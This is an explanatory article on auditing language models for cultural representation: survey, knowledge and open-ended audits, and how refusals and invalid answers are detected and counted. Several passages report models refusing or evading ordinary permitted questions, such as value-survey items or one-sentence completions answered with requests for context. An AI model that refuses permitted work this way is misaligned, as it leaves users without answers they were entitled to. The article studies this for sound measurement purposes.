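# Auditing large language models for cultural representation: how to count refusals and invalid answers

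## What do cultural audits measure, and which responses can they not score?

A cultural audit is a test that gives one or more large language models a fixed set of prompts and measures which cultures their answers reflect, favour or show knowledge of. The result is usually a percentage, a score or a point on a map. It is based only on the responses that the auditor could score, and models often return responses that cannot be scored.

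A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. The text a user sends it is called the prompt. The model computes a probability for each candidate for the next token, which is a word or word fragment. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026), an audit against opinion surveys in Asia, gives the example of a multiple-choice question on which a model puts 70% on option A, 20% on B, 8% on C and 2% on D. To write a response, the software normally draws tokens at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can yield A on one run and B on the next. A response produced this way is called a sampled response. Auditors can also make the software take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding, or read the probabilities directly without generating a response, as *Mind the Gap* does.

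After a model learns from text, developers adjust it so that its responses conform to human norms, a step known as alignment. *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* points out that each company does this according to its own priorities. This training teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, but they also refuse others. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages. Some models declined to answer on the grounds that they had no personal values. Other refusals, for example on suicide, probably came from safeguards against harmful content.

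### Three kinds of audit

**Value surveys** use a questionnaire written for people. Auditors often choose the World Values Survey, which has surveyed more than 450,000 people in 120 countries since 1981 (Policy Institute at King's College London, *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*). A typical item from the survey's 2017–2021 questionnaire is "How important is God in your life?", answered on a scale from 1 (not at all important) to 10 (very important). Other items also use a ten-point scale to ask whether abortion, divorce or the death penalty can be justified. The auditor gives the model the same question and scale, then compares its answer with each country's average.

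People also leave some survey questions unanswered. Interviewers have one code for "don't know" and another for "no answer/refused", and they are not allowed to read either aloud as an option. Few people in the United States leave the question about the importance of God unanswered. The entry *Importance of God (Q164)* (2024) in the catalogue of the International Household Survey Network lists 18 of 2,596 people without an answer, or 0.7%.

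Many auditors then place the model on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, a chart of the world's societies named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. Its vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how large a role religious doctrine plays. Its horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes this axis as people's freedom from family obligations in planning their lives. A society's position depends on ten indicators, listed in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026): happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, petition signing, the importance of God, the justifiability of homosexuality and of abortion, national pride, post-materialism (whether people rank goals such as free speech above order and stable prices) and an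 autonomy index built from the qualities people want children to learn.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, show how a model gets onto this map. They took the average answers of 88 countries to the ten items and standardised them, so that every item had the same mean and spread. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the items along which countries differ most. The two leading sums, PC₁ and PC₂, become map coordinates after a rescaling:

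x = 1.81 · PC₁ + 0.38  y = 1.61 · PC₂ − 0.01

The same arithmetic converts a model's ten answers into a position on the map. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored (3.66, 0.18), well into the self-expression half, and the other nine models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place also landed in that half. They could not place two of the twelve models they tested. Llama 3.1 8B declined the items on homosexuality and abortion under every prompt, and AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic, declined the one on national pride. A weighted sum can't be computed with a term missing, so refusing a single item keeps a model off the map.

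Value surveys can also test a model's estimates of other people's values. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to estimate how a named country's population would divide among the answer options. Across 40 countries, the estimates were generally close to the latest surveyed position, though they tended to lag it by several years. Daryani and colleagues discarded refusals and empty or malformed replies, and asked again until they had ten usable replies for each question.

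**Knowledge tests** score a model's answers against an answer key. For *BLEND*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote 500 question templates about daily life, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in [country]?", and localised them for 16 countries and regions. Five people from each place supplied the acceptable answers, and a model scores a point if its answer matches any of theirs. The models of that time averaged 79.22% on the United States in English and 12.18% on Ethiopia in Amharic. The scoring excluded any question if three or more local annotators did not know the answer.

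**Open-ended representation audits** ask questions that name no country and record which one the model picks. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked, for instance, what values shape family life in an unspecified place, and told the model to be brief and choose the place itself. They had 1,320 such questions in 24 languages, or 31,680 prompts per model. A second language model, the judge, then extracted the places each response mentioned or implied. Most references were to countries where the prompt's language is official. Among other countries, Japan and the United States were mentioned most. The judge could also report that it found no place, and these missing responses ranged from 877 for DeepSeek to 4,815 for Command R.

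*Location Not Found* (2026) uses a related design, with questions whose answers depend on the language they are asked in. Its guidelines for question writers rule out phrases such as "your country", which imply a human respondent or a particular place, but allow questions that have no answer in some languages. For example, "sun" has no grammatical gender in English, so a model that gives no gender when asked in English has not made a mistake.

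### The numbers auditors report

Suppose an audit sends N prompts and gets V valid answers, meaning answers from which its scoring rule can extract what the audit measures. The validity rate is v = V/N.

The simplest result is a **share**, which is the number of answers with some property, such as naming Japan, divided by a total. The **number of distinct countries** is how many countries appear at least once. It ignores how often each one appears, so a model that names Japan 990 times and ten other countries once each scores 11, the same as a model that spreads its answers evenly over 11 countries.

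**Normalised entropy** fills that gap by measuring how evenly the answers are spread. If p₁, p₂, … are the shares of the countries named, and K is the number of countries, then

E = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K

E is 1 when all K countries are equally common and approaches 0 as one country's share approaches 1. Suppose 80 valid answers consist of 40 for Japan, 20 for the United States, 10 for India and 10 for France. The shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. With logarithms to base 2, the numerator is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75. The denominator is log₂ 4 = 2, so E = 0.875.

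That figure uses K = 4, the number of countries the model named. An auditor who sets K to 195, the number of countries the model could have named, divides the same 1.75 by 7.61 and gets 0.23. Normalized entropies from two audits are comparable only if both use the same K.

For value surveys the usual quantity is a **distance to a country's mean answer**. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 1, squares the difference between the model's answer and the country's mean, and averages over the questions. For Q questions, with a_q the model's answer to question q and m_q the country's mean:

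D = [(a₁ − m₁)² + … + (a_Q − m_Q)²] / Q

If a model answers 4 to the God question and an imaginary country has a mean of 7, their values on the new scale are 3/9 and 6/9, and the squared difference is 0.11. For comparison, Libovický computed the same distance between real populations and found 0.009 between the United States and the United Kingdom and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. How an auditor generates the responses can change a model's distance by more than these gaps between countries. When Libovický had a Mistral model reason before answering, its distance from the American averages was 0.022 with sampled responses and 0.188 with greedy decoding.

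**Accuracy**, the metric of knowledge tests, is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.

### What comes back instead of an answer

The replies below are invented. Each responds to the prompt "How important is God in your life?", which includes an instruction to give a number from 1 to 10.

| Type of response | Example | What the auditor can score |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answer | "7" | 7 |
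| Disclaimed answer | "As an AI I have no religious beliefs, but my answer is 7." | 7, if the scoring rule can find the number behind the caveat |
| Soft refusal | "Believers may say 10 and atheists 1. Whose view are you interested in?" | Nothing: two numbers, neither of them given as the answer |
| Refusal | "I can't answer questions about personal faith." | Nothing |
| Off-format response | "God matters a good deal to me." | An opinion, but no number |
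| Empty response | (no text) | Nothing |

The last four are invalid responses. Which replies count as invalid depends partly on the scoring rule. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn read the replies their software could not process and coded "between 5 and 7" as a 6. A script that accepts only a single digit would discard that reply.

Disclaimed answers are a different problem, because a reply can be valid in form but contain no information about culture. When Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked how important leisure time was, GPT-4 sometimes answered 1, "very important", and sometimes 4, "not at all important". The 4 came with the explanation that an artificial intelligence needs no leisure. Averaging the two would mix an opinion about human life with a statement about software. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found the same pattern in other models whenever the prompt did not specify a human point of view, and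 they used such prompts only to count valid replies.

Of 307,824 prompts, 93.5% produced a valid reply, but the rate varied widely between models. Qwen answered validly every time, GPT-4 on 77.1% of prompts and GPT-3.5 on 76.4%. The rate also varied by question, with pride in one's citizenship drawing the fewest valid replies, followed by the justifiability of abortion. Both subjects are among the ten indicators behind the cultural map. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their rates are weak evidence about current ones. But in any audit, a single overall validity rate can hide a model or question with far fewer valid replies than the rest.

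Auditors who read probabilities instead of text encounter none of the response types in the table. A model that would have declined in writing still yields a percentage for each option, so the data don't show the refusal. Avoiding unscorable responses this way may not be worthwhile, however. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn cite research in which the most probable first token disagreed with the written answer more than half the time for some models, so they scored the text instead.

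### One count, two percentages

Suppose an auditor sends a model 100 open-ended prompts that each ask about a custom and let the model choose the place. Sixty responses name a country. The other 40 are refusals, soft refusals, replies about "many cultures" and a few blanks. Of the 60 valid answers, 30 name Japan.

Divided by all prompts, Japan's share is 30/100, or 30%. Divided by valid answers, it is 30/60, or 50%. The validity rate links the two:

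share of all prompts = v × share of valid answers = 0.6 × 50% = 30%

Both figures are arithmetically correct. A person who sent these prompts would read about Japan 30% of the time, but when the model names a country, it names Japan 50% of the time. If an auditor reports "Japan: 50%" without stating that there were 60 valid answers, readers can't calculate the 30%. In some published audits, the models' ranking depends on which figure is reported.

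## How do auditors decide that a response is valid, and how often are they wrong?

Both percentages depend on V, the number of valid answers, which can be miscounted. Audits often produce tens of thousands of responses, so auditors use software to sort them. The software can reject a response that contains an answer or accept one that doesn't. Soft refusals and disclaimed answers are hard to sort because a soft refusal may contain no phrase like "I cannot", and a disclaimed answer often starts like a refusal.

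### Exact matching

The strictest rule accepts a response only if it is exactly an allowed answer. On the question about God, "7" passes and "My answer is 7" fails. This rule almost never accepts a refusal, because a refusal contains other text. But it also discards answers that come with a disclaimer or an explanation, so a model that often adds them gets a lower validity rate than one that gives only the answer, even if both answer equally often.

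Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a rule of this kind in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They asked GPT-5 and three later models how people in 90 societies would rate 150 everyday scenarios, such as arguing at a party, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). They compared the estimates with a survey of 25,422 people. They instructed the models to write only the estimate, counted a response as valid only if it was a bare number, and averaged up to five valid responses for each society and scenario.

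Some refusals also contained a number on the scale, as in this invented example: "I can't generalise about Peruvians, but most people would rate this around 1.2." A looser rule would record 1.2 as the estimate for Peru. Eriksson and colleagues counted such replies as refusals because the model had declined to answer about the named society and had given a general estimate instead. Recording the number would also pull Peru towards the general estimate and make societies look more alike, which is the tendency the study set out to measure.

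GPT-5 gave all 195 refusals, which made up 0.24% of its 82,935 calls (requests to the model). That total includes a separate set of questions about change over time. Another 84 calls returned no content, mostly because the request failed. The three later models returned only a number every time.

A fault in the study's own software lost far more data than the refusals did. The main comparison had 67,340 GPT-5 calls, but the parser, which extracts ratings from replies, recorded a rating for only 15.6% of them. Eriksson and colleagues developed two hypotheses from the incomplete data and preregistered them (put them on public record) before testing them on the three later models. They fixed the fault only after preregistering the hypotheses. Because they had saved every reply in full, they could extract all the ratings again.

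| GPT-5 result | With the fault | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the model's estimates across societies, divided by the spread in the survey | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Average correlation between the model's estimates and the survey across societies | 0.209 | 0.27 |
| Correlation between the model's accuracy on a scenario and how often people call the behaviour vulgar, controlling for how much societies differ | 0.464 | 0.52 |

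All 10,503 ratings that the parser stored matched the saved replies. But the study had 13,468 combinations of society and scenario, so the faulty data held less than one rating per combination, on average, instead of five. Averages of fewer ratings are noisier, which widens the spread of estimates and weakens correlations. All three changes in the table are consistent with this.

The hypotheses survived because they predicted only directions: a spread ratio below 1 and a positive correlation with vulgarity. Both predictions held in all three later models. A hypothesis that predicted a specific value, such as a ratio of 0.58, would have incorporated a parsing error. Auditors can catch such errors by comparing the number of stored answers with the number of calls, but can correct them only if they keep the raw replies.

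### Keyword lists

A keyword detector flags a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a list, such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The method costs little to run, gives the same result every time and is easy for others to check, but it misses refusals that use none of the listed phrases. In one audit, it missed 20 refusals because of a mismatched apostrophe in words like "can't". It also flags valid answers that contain a listed phrase, such as "As an AI I have no religious beliefs, but my answer is 7" or a description of gift-giving that quotes a polite "I cannot accept this".

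Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, checked their refusal detector by hand. To test whether a model treats users differently according to their stated race or their dialect, they gave two models the openings of Wikipedia sentences and asked for a one-sentence response. Their detector used a list of 13 phrases, chosen after they examined 250 sample prompts. Two reviewers both read the same 504 responses, of which the detector had flagged 168. All 168 were refusals, so precision, the share of flagged responses that really are refusals, was 1.000. Among the other 336, one reviewer found three missed refusals and the other found two. Average recall, the share of real refusals that the detector flags, was therefore 0.985.

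Recall may be lower in the full data than in the sample. Haq and Saldías balanced their sample to include enough refusals, so a third of it was flagged responses. In the full data, the detector flagged 13.2% of Gemma 3's responses (1,743 of 13,206) and none of the other model's. Half of the sample's 336 unflagged responses came from Gemma. If all the missed refusals were among those 168, about 1.5% of them were refusals. At that rate, Gemma's 11,463 unflagged responses in the full data would include about 170 missed refusals, and recall would be roughly 91%.

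Of the 1,743 flagged responses, 38 were explicit refusals. The other 1,705 were requests for clarification or similar evasions, identified by phrases such as "please provide" and "provide the full prompt". Haq and Saldías code these as soft refusals. They argue that the task required a one-sentence completion, which the user did not get, and that a real need for more context would not depend on who the user is, since the sentence openings were identical. Counting soft refusals raises the refusal rate from 0.3% to 13.2%. The distinction between soft and explicit refusals does not affect the validity rate, because neither contains an answer.

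### Judge models and trained classifiers

A list of refusal phrases tailored to one task can do well on it, but general lists do worse. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a list of 31 phrases on 200 responses from 32 models. The list caught 53 of the 94 refusals that human annotators had found. It missed the other 41 mostly because the models declined in indirect language. It also wrongly flagged four of the 106 other responses.

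The usual alternatives are a judge model, which sorts responses using written instructions, and a classifier, which is trained on labelled examples. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a classifier with phrase matching on a mix of unsafe prompts and harmless ones that look similar. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) had the harder task of working out which option a model had chosen in an opinion survey, or whether it had refused. The table gives each method's agreement with human labels.

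| Study | Phrase or string matching | Judge model | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 77.5% | 94.0% | 90.0% |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | 90.0% | not tested | 96.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 55% | 35% with no examples, 72% with four | 99% |

The 35% result shows why auditors should check a judge before relying on it. Wang and colleagues used a small Mistral model, which did worse than string matching when given no examples. Training the same model on 80 labelled responses raised its accuracy to 96%. Today's judges are much stronger, but an auditor still has to show that a given judge works on the audit's own responses. Trained classifiers need the same check because, as *Measuring What Matters* (2025) notes, the publicly available ones learned from generic data and may miss the way a particular application refuses.

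A judge's decision also depends on the definition in its instructions, and definitions differ on the hard cases. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), the judge looks for "abstention". Under its instructions, a balanced statement of several views counts as an abstention when the question is subjective, and a direct answer has no disclaimers. A judge following these instructions could well discard "As an AI I have no religious beliefs, but my answer is 7", which a judge instructed only to extract the number would keep.

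*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) studied models that edited people's posts. Under its instructions, a moralising text is not a refusal if it is a valid edit. The study ran the judge twice on each response and flagged a refusal if either run found one. This catches more refusals than a single run but also produces more false alarms.

*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) added a third category, partial refusal, for responses that mix refusing and complying, and counted each as half a refusal. The judge agreed with a human on 248 of 250 responses, and in both disagreements it chose "partial" where the human chose "full". Half-counts can work for a refusal rate, but an auditor running a value survey also needs to know whether there is a number to record. The auditor therefore has to ask the judge separately whether the model declined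 and what answer, if any, it gave.

### Human coding

All of these accuracy figures are calculated as if the human labels were correct, but people also disagree with each other. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, the two annotators agreed on 90.5% of the responses. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With that much disagreement, the gap between the judge's 94.0% and a perfect score is hard to interpret. Haq and Saldías's reviewers agreed on 99.8% of responses, with a kappa of 0.996. Their task was probably easier, because each response was supposed to be a single sentence and they worked from written rules for telling a soft refusal from an answer.

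Human coders can code answers that software can't parse, but they sometimes have to supply a value the model didn't give, as when Bulté and Rigouts Terryn turned "between 5 and 7" into a 6. The main obstacle is labour. Wang and colleagues labelled 2,070 responses by hand just to train and test their classifier. Large audits therefore mostly use human coders to check a sample of the software's output.

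### Two-stage pipelines

An auditor can also accept exact matches and send only the remaining responses to a judge. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models to assign emergency calls to one of five priority levels. The call transcripts, in English and Mandarin Chinese, came in pairs that differed only in a detail about a person's religious appearance, gender or race. Software accepted any response that exactly matched one of the five labels. GPT-4o-mini read the ambiguous responses and returned the intended label, "REFUSED" or "UNCLEAR". The models gave 19,800 responses in total. Refusals and unclear replies made up 0.1% of responses in the religion and gender scenarios and 0.4% in the race scenarios.

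This design recovers the disclaimed answers that exact matching would lose, and it limits the judge's mistakes to the responses it reads. Soft refusals remain a risk, because a judge told to find the intended label may pick one from a reply that discusses two levels and chooses neither. The risk is higher for models that explain their answers, since more of their replies go to the judge. Reporting the share of each model's responses that the judge read lets readers see how much the model's score depends on it.

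### Reading the first token

Auditors who read token probabilities, as in *Mind the Gap*, have no text to classify, so their data don't record refusals. A common version of this method treats the option letter with the highest first-token probability as the model's answer.

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) used yes-or-no questions and discarded every token that did not mean "yes" or "no". This removed refusals, because the discarded tokens included the "As" that opens "As an AI model I cannot". Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to "As", 6% to "yes" and 4% to "no", so that a user would get a refusal nine times out of ten. If the auditor drops "As" and rescales the rest to add up to 100%, the result is 60% "yes".

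In 2024, Wang and colleagues measured how often a model's first token disagreed with its written answer. They asked six models 414 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, ten times each with the options in a different order. They also counted "Refused" as an option when reading the first token. For Llama 2 7B, the first token and the written answer disagreed in up to 66.2% of cases. The rate for the larger Llama 2 70B was 13.3%.

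Refusals were an important cause of disagreement between the first token and the written answer. Llama 2 7B refused in writing up to 51.4% of the time, and in a separate knowledge test it refused every question on moral scenarios. But many disagreements had other causes. Some models open with a pleasantry such as "Sure", so the first token contains no answer. The prompt could also distort the first token. When it included a sample question with the line "Answer: C", the first token of Llama 2 70B pointed to C about 85% of the time, whatever the question, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

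These models are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Later work still supports using the written answer rather than the first token. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, introduced typos, swapped words and reordered options, and found that written answers changed less than first-token answers in three of four models. The exception was a Mistral model whose first-token and written answers rarely disagreed.

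The largest comparison, *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), covers 32 million simulated answers to American and German political surveys. It compares eight ways of getting an answer from ten newer models and recommends against those based on token probabilities. These methods were less stable and more likely to produce invalid responses, especially with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. When Ahnert and colleagues reversed or relabelled the answer options, the larger models' first-token answers agreed with a kappa of only 0.27, compared with 0.74 when the software allowed the model to write only a valid option. That restriction makes refusing impossible, which creates a different problem for an audit. The models were also playing specified voters, so the results are weaker evidence about surveys of a model's own values.

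Auditors cannot use token probabilities for some models because the developers do not disclose them. Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, gave this as a reason for using string matching to sort written replies into "yes", "no" and "refuse".

### What errors do to the validity rate

Let s be the classifier's sensitivity, here the share of valid answers that it accepts, and f its false-positive rate, the share of invalid responses that it also accepts. The measured validity rate is then

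measured rate = s × v + f × (1 − v)

The phrase list in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* provides a real example, if every response that was not a refusal counts as valid. The human annotators found 106 valid responses out of 200, so v = 0.53. The list accepted 102 of the 106, so s = 0.962. It also accepted 41 of the 94 refusals, so f = 0.436. The measured rate is

0.962 × 0.53 + 0.436 × 0.47 = 0.715

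An auditor who relied on the list would report a validity rate of 71.5% instead of 53%.

If s and f are known, the auditor can solve the equation for v:

v = (measured rate − f) / (s − f) = (0.715 − 0.436) / (0.962 − 0.436) = 0.53

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, with s and f estimated from a human-labelled sample. When the classifier is poor, the denominator s − f is close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this makes the corrected figure unstable.

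These errors also distort comparisons between groups. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows that if a classifier has the same error rates in two groups, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by s − f. For the phrase list, s − f is 0.526. Suppose a model's true validity rate is 90% in English and 60% in Amharic. The measured rates would be 90.9% and 75.2%, which reduces the gap from 30 points to about 16.

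The error rates are unlikely to be equal across languages, because a list of English phrases will miss nearly every refusal written in Amharic. If f = 1 for Amharic and s is unchanged, its measured validity rate is 97.7%, so the language in which the model refuses most would appear to have the fewest refusals. Correcting with error rates measured in English would not help. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem. It applied the correction to one kind of comparison that its labelled sample left out, so it had to assume that the error rates were the same there. Auditors can avoid this assumption by having people label a sample of responses in each language.

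## Should results be divided by all prompts or by valid answers?

An auditor who has counted the valid answers can divide a result by that number or by the number of prompts. The validity rate links the two percentages:

share of all prompts = validity rate × share of valid answers

If N prompts produce V valid answers, and n of those name Japan, then n/N = (V/N) × (n/V), because V cancels out. The share of all prompts is therefore never larger than the share of valid answers, and the gap between them is (1 − v) × the share of valid answers, where v = V/N.

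This gap is often too small to matter. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which tests how models assign responsibility and blame, 98.49% of outputs were valid. At that rate, a result of 50% of valid answers becomes 49.2% of all prompts, compared with 30% in the earlier example, where 60 of 100 responses were valid.

### What each share measures

Dividing by all prompts measures what users will encounter. If a model names Japan in half of its answers but answers only a tenth of prompts, only 5% of prompts will produce an answer that names Japan. This is the better figure when the concern is exposure or harm.

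*BBQ* (2021), a test of social bias in question answering, uses the equation for this reason. Some of its questions can't be answered from the text supplied, so the correct choice is "unknown". *BBQ* first computes a bias score from the answers other than "unknown". *PakBBQ* (2025), an adaptation for Pakistan, writes this score as 2 × (biased answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1. *BBQ* then multiplies the score by the share of questions on which the model did not choose "unknown", on the grounds that a biased answer "is more harmful if it happens more often".

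Suppose a model chooses "unknown" on 80 of 100 such questions, a stereotyped answer on 15 and a non-stereotyped one on 5. The first score is 2 × 15/20 − 1 = 0.5, and the scaled score is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. *BharatBBQ* (2025), an Indian adaptation, gets the same result in one step by dividing the difference between the two kinds of answer by all the questions: (15 − 5)/100 = 0.1. When the text does supply the answer, BharatBBQ divides by the answers other than "unknown", so one benchmark can need both denominators.

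Dividing by all prompts also keeps refusals in the calculation. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) classified every response before scoring any, on the grounds that refusals reveal something about the test and should not be discarded as missing data. Five of the eight models it tested gave valid answers to more than 97% of calls. Claude gave valid answers to 63.3% and refused 18.4%, while Hermes gave valid answers to 37.1%.

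Dividing by all prompts can also make a formatting problem look like a weak preference. Hermes's output was malformed on 54.3% of calls, which accounted for most of its missing answers. If a model with the same validity rate named Japan in half of its valid answers, Japan's share of all prompts would be about 19%.

The share of valid answers measures what the model says when it answers. It suits questions about a model's preferences because it separates which country the model picks from how often it picks any country. Some metrics can only be calculated from valid answers. For example, the distance between a model's answer and a country's mean answer requires a number, which a refusal doesn't provide. Recording the refusal as zero would invent an extreme opinion. In their audit of emergency dispatch, Guey and colleagues left non-responses out of the bias calculation and reported them separately,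 so they could still see whether a model refused more often for one group.

Dividing by valid answers describes only the answers given, and the missing ones might have been different. A model can also earn a good score from a handful of answers. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* excludes invalid outputs from its scores, but it reports the validity rate for each model, task and type of prompt, and warns against judging a model that rarely answers by its score alone.

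*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), an audit of European values, instead compares models only on questions that all of them answered. This removes differences caused by models answering different questions. But if even one model doesn't answer a question, that question is dropped for every model, and sensitive questions are the most likely to be dropped.

Auditors don't have to choose just one figure, because any two of the three quantities in the equation give the third. If they publish either share with the validity rate, readers can calculate the other share.

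### A bias score that falls when a model refuses

The denominator matters more when the auditor subtracts a benchmark from the share. *Location Not Found* asks models questions such as "What is the legal drinking age?" in 12 languages and measures how often they give the American answer. That answer can also be correct elsewhere, as 21 is in Indonesia, so the score for bias towards the United States is the observed frequency of the American answer minus the frequency expected from the answer key. On average, the observed frequency was 50% and the expected frequency was 26%, giving a score of 0.24.

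The observed frequency is calculated over all responses. In 18.2% of them, the judge found neither the American answer nor any local one. This rate ranged from 5% to 51% across models, and from 11.3% in English to 27.8% in Hebrew. Each such response lowers the observed frequency but leaves the expected frequency unchanged. Suppose two models both give the American answer in 60% of their valid answers, but one answers every prompt and the other refuses half. With an expected frequency of 26%, the first scores 0.60 − 0.26 = 0.34, while the second scores 0.30 − 0.26 = 0.04 and looks almost unbiased because of its refusals.

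*Location Not Found* tests for this effect. Across models, the bias score correlated at 0.80 with the share of responses that contained an answer. Recomputing the score from those responses alone produced a ranking that had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the original. The paper calls the ranking highly stable, which is fair for the broad pattern but not for individual positions. Among 32 models, that correlation corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) move of almost six places.

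The paper's second score, for bias between countries that share a language, is not affected in this way. It divides the matches for one country by the matches for all countries, so a response with no answer adds nothing to either number.

### The CROQ audit, recalculated

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, the April 2026 audit by Fernandez de Landa and colleagues, reports enough detail to compare the two denominators. GPT-5.1 drafted its Culture-Related Open Questions (CROQ), which cover 66 subtopics, and the researchers removed repetitions and accidental references to places. Each of the eight models received 31,680 prompts, 1,320 in each of 24 languages. The models are older, so the figures below illustrate the method better than they describe current systems.

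The judge, GPT-4o mini, could list up to five places per response. If it found none, the response went into a column headed "NA", which doesn't distinguish refusals from answers about no particular place. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues checked the judge by hand on 264 responses in English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque, and found it 98% accurate at identifying the country.

The audit's main measure is how often each model refers to "own" countries, meaning those where the prompt's language is official. For all eight models, the published percentages match the counts divided by all 31,680 prompts. The last column below, which is not in the paper, shows the percentages recalculated from the published counts with missing responses removed from the denominator. Ranks are in brackets.

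| Model | Missing responses | Own-country references ÷ all prompts | Own-country references ÷ valid answers (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,136 | 78.2% (1) | 81.1% (1) |
| Magistral Small | 2,485 | 72.7% (2) | 78.9% (2) |
| Qwen3 Next | 1,502 | 71.3% (3) | 74.8% (3) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 877 | 69.2% (4) | 71.1% (4) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 887 | 65.6% (5) | 67.5% (7) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2,063 | 65.0% (6) | 69.5% (5) |
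| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,853 | 63.7% (7) | 67.6% (6) |
| Command R | 4,815 | 43.3% (8) | 51.0% (8) |

Command R changes most, because its validity rate is only 84.8%. It stays last, but its gap to the next model shrinks from 20 points to 16. Llama falls from fifth to seventh, behind Claude and Gemini, but Llama and Gemini are less than 0.2 points apart and are better described as tied. The audit's broad finding, that models mostly choose countries where the prompt's language is official, holds with either denominator.

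Dividing by valid answers instead of all prompts reverses the order of two models if the leader's advantage in the share of all prompts is proportionally smaller than its advantage in the rate of valid answers. Llama made 1.009 times as many own-country references as Claude but gave 1.040 times as many valid answers, so Claude ranks higher when results are divided by valid answers.

Changing the denominator can't reverse a comparison between two countries within one model, because both counts are divided by the same number. Excluding own-country references, Japan is ahead of the United States in five models, behind in two, and tied in Gemini at 1,493 references each, whether or not missing responses are removed.

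### Larger changes between languages

Missing responses are spread much less evenly across languages than across models. Together, the eight models received 10,560 prompts in each language. German had 71 missing responses, while Hausa had 3,270, a fifth of all missing responses in the audit. The table shows five of the 24 languages, again with the last column recalculated from the published counts.

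| Language | Missing responses | Own-country references ÷ all prompts | Own-country references ÷ valid answers (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assamese | 140 | 82.7% (1) | 83.8% (6) |
| Bengali | 1,189 | 77.8% (4) | 87.7% (1) |
| Hindi | 1,706 | 70.4% (12) | 83.9% (5) |
| French | 136 | 56.4% (20) | 57.1% (21) |
| Hausa | 3,270 | 51.0% (21) | 73.9% (12) |

Models refer to own countries slightly less often in Hausa than in French when results are divided by all prompts, but far more often when they are divided by valid answers. This affects how well the data support the conclusion by Fernandez de Landa and colleagues that models fall back on own countries in languages with little training text. Hausa has very little, and its 51% looks like an exception only when missing responses are included in the total.

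The paper deals with this by including a further column that adds own-country references and missing responses together, which treats the two as equivalent. Hausa reaches 82% in this column, close to Assamese at 84%, although almost a third of Hausa responses are missing and hardly any Assamese ones are. Two separate columns would be clearer.

The Hausa figure may also be unreliable because the researchers did not check the judge in Hausa. The judge may have failed to recognise places named in some of the 3,270 responses. If so, the validity rate is too low, and dividing by the recorded number of valid answers leaves out responses that should have counted.

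An auditor who combines results across languages must also choose how to weight each language. Each language supplies 4.2% of the prompts, but Hausa supplies only 3.1% of the valid answers, so pooling all valid answers gives Hausa less weight than the other languages. *Location Not Found* avoids a similar problem by computing its scores for each language and then averaging them.

### References are not the same as responses

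One response can name up to five places, so the CROQ percentages are not strictly shares of responses. The published counts show that many responses named more than one. Korean had 10,560 prompts, but its missing responses, own-country references and references to the 12 other countries listed add up to 13,062. Magistral had 31,680 prompts, and the same sum is 32,295.

The 6,191 own-country references in the Korean data equal 59% of all prompts and 69% of valid answers. They are at most 54% of all references, since the paper lists 11,482 references in Korean and omits those to countries mentioned less often. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues describe their percentages as the concentration of references, but the figures are references per 100 prompts.

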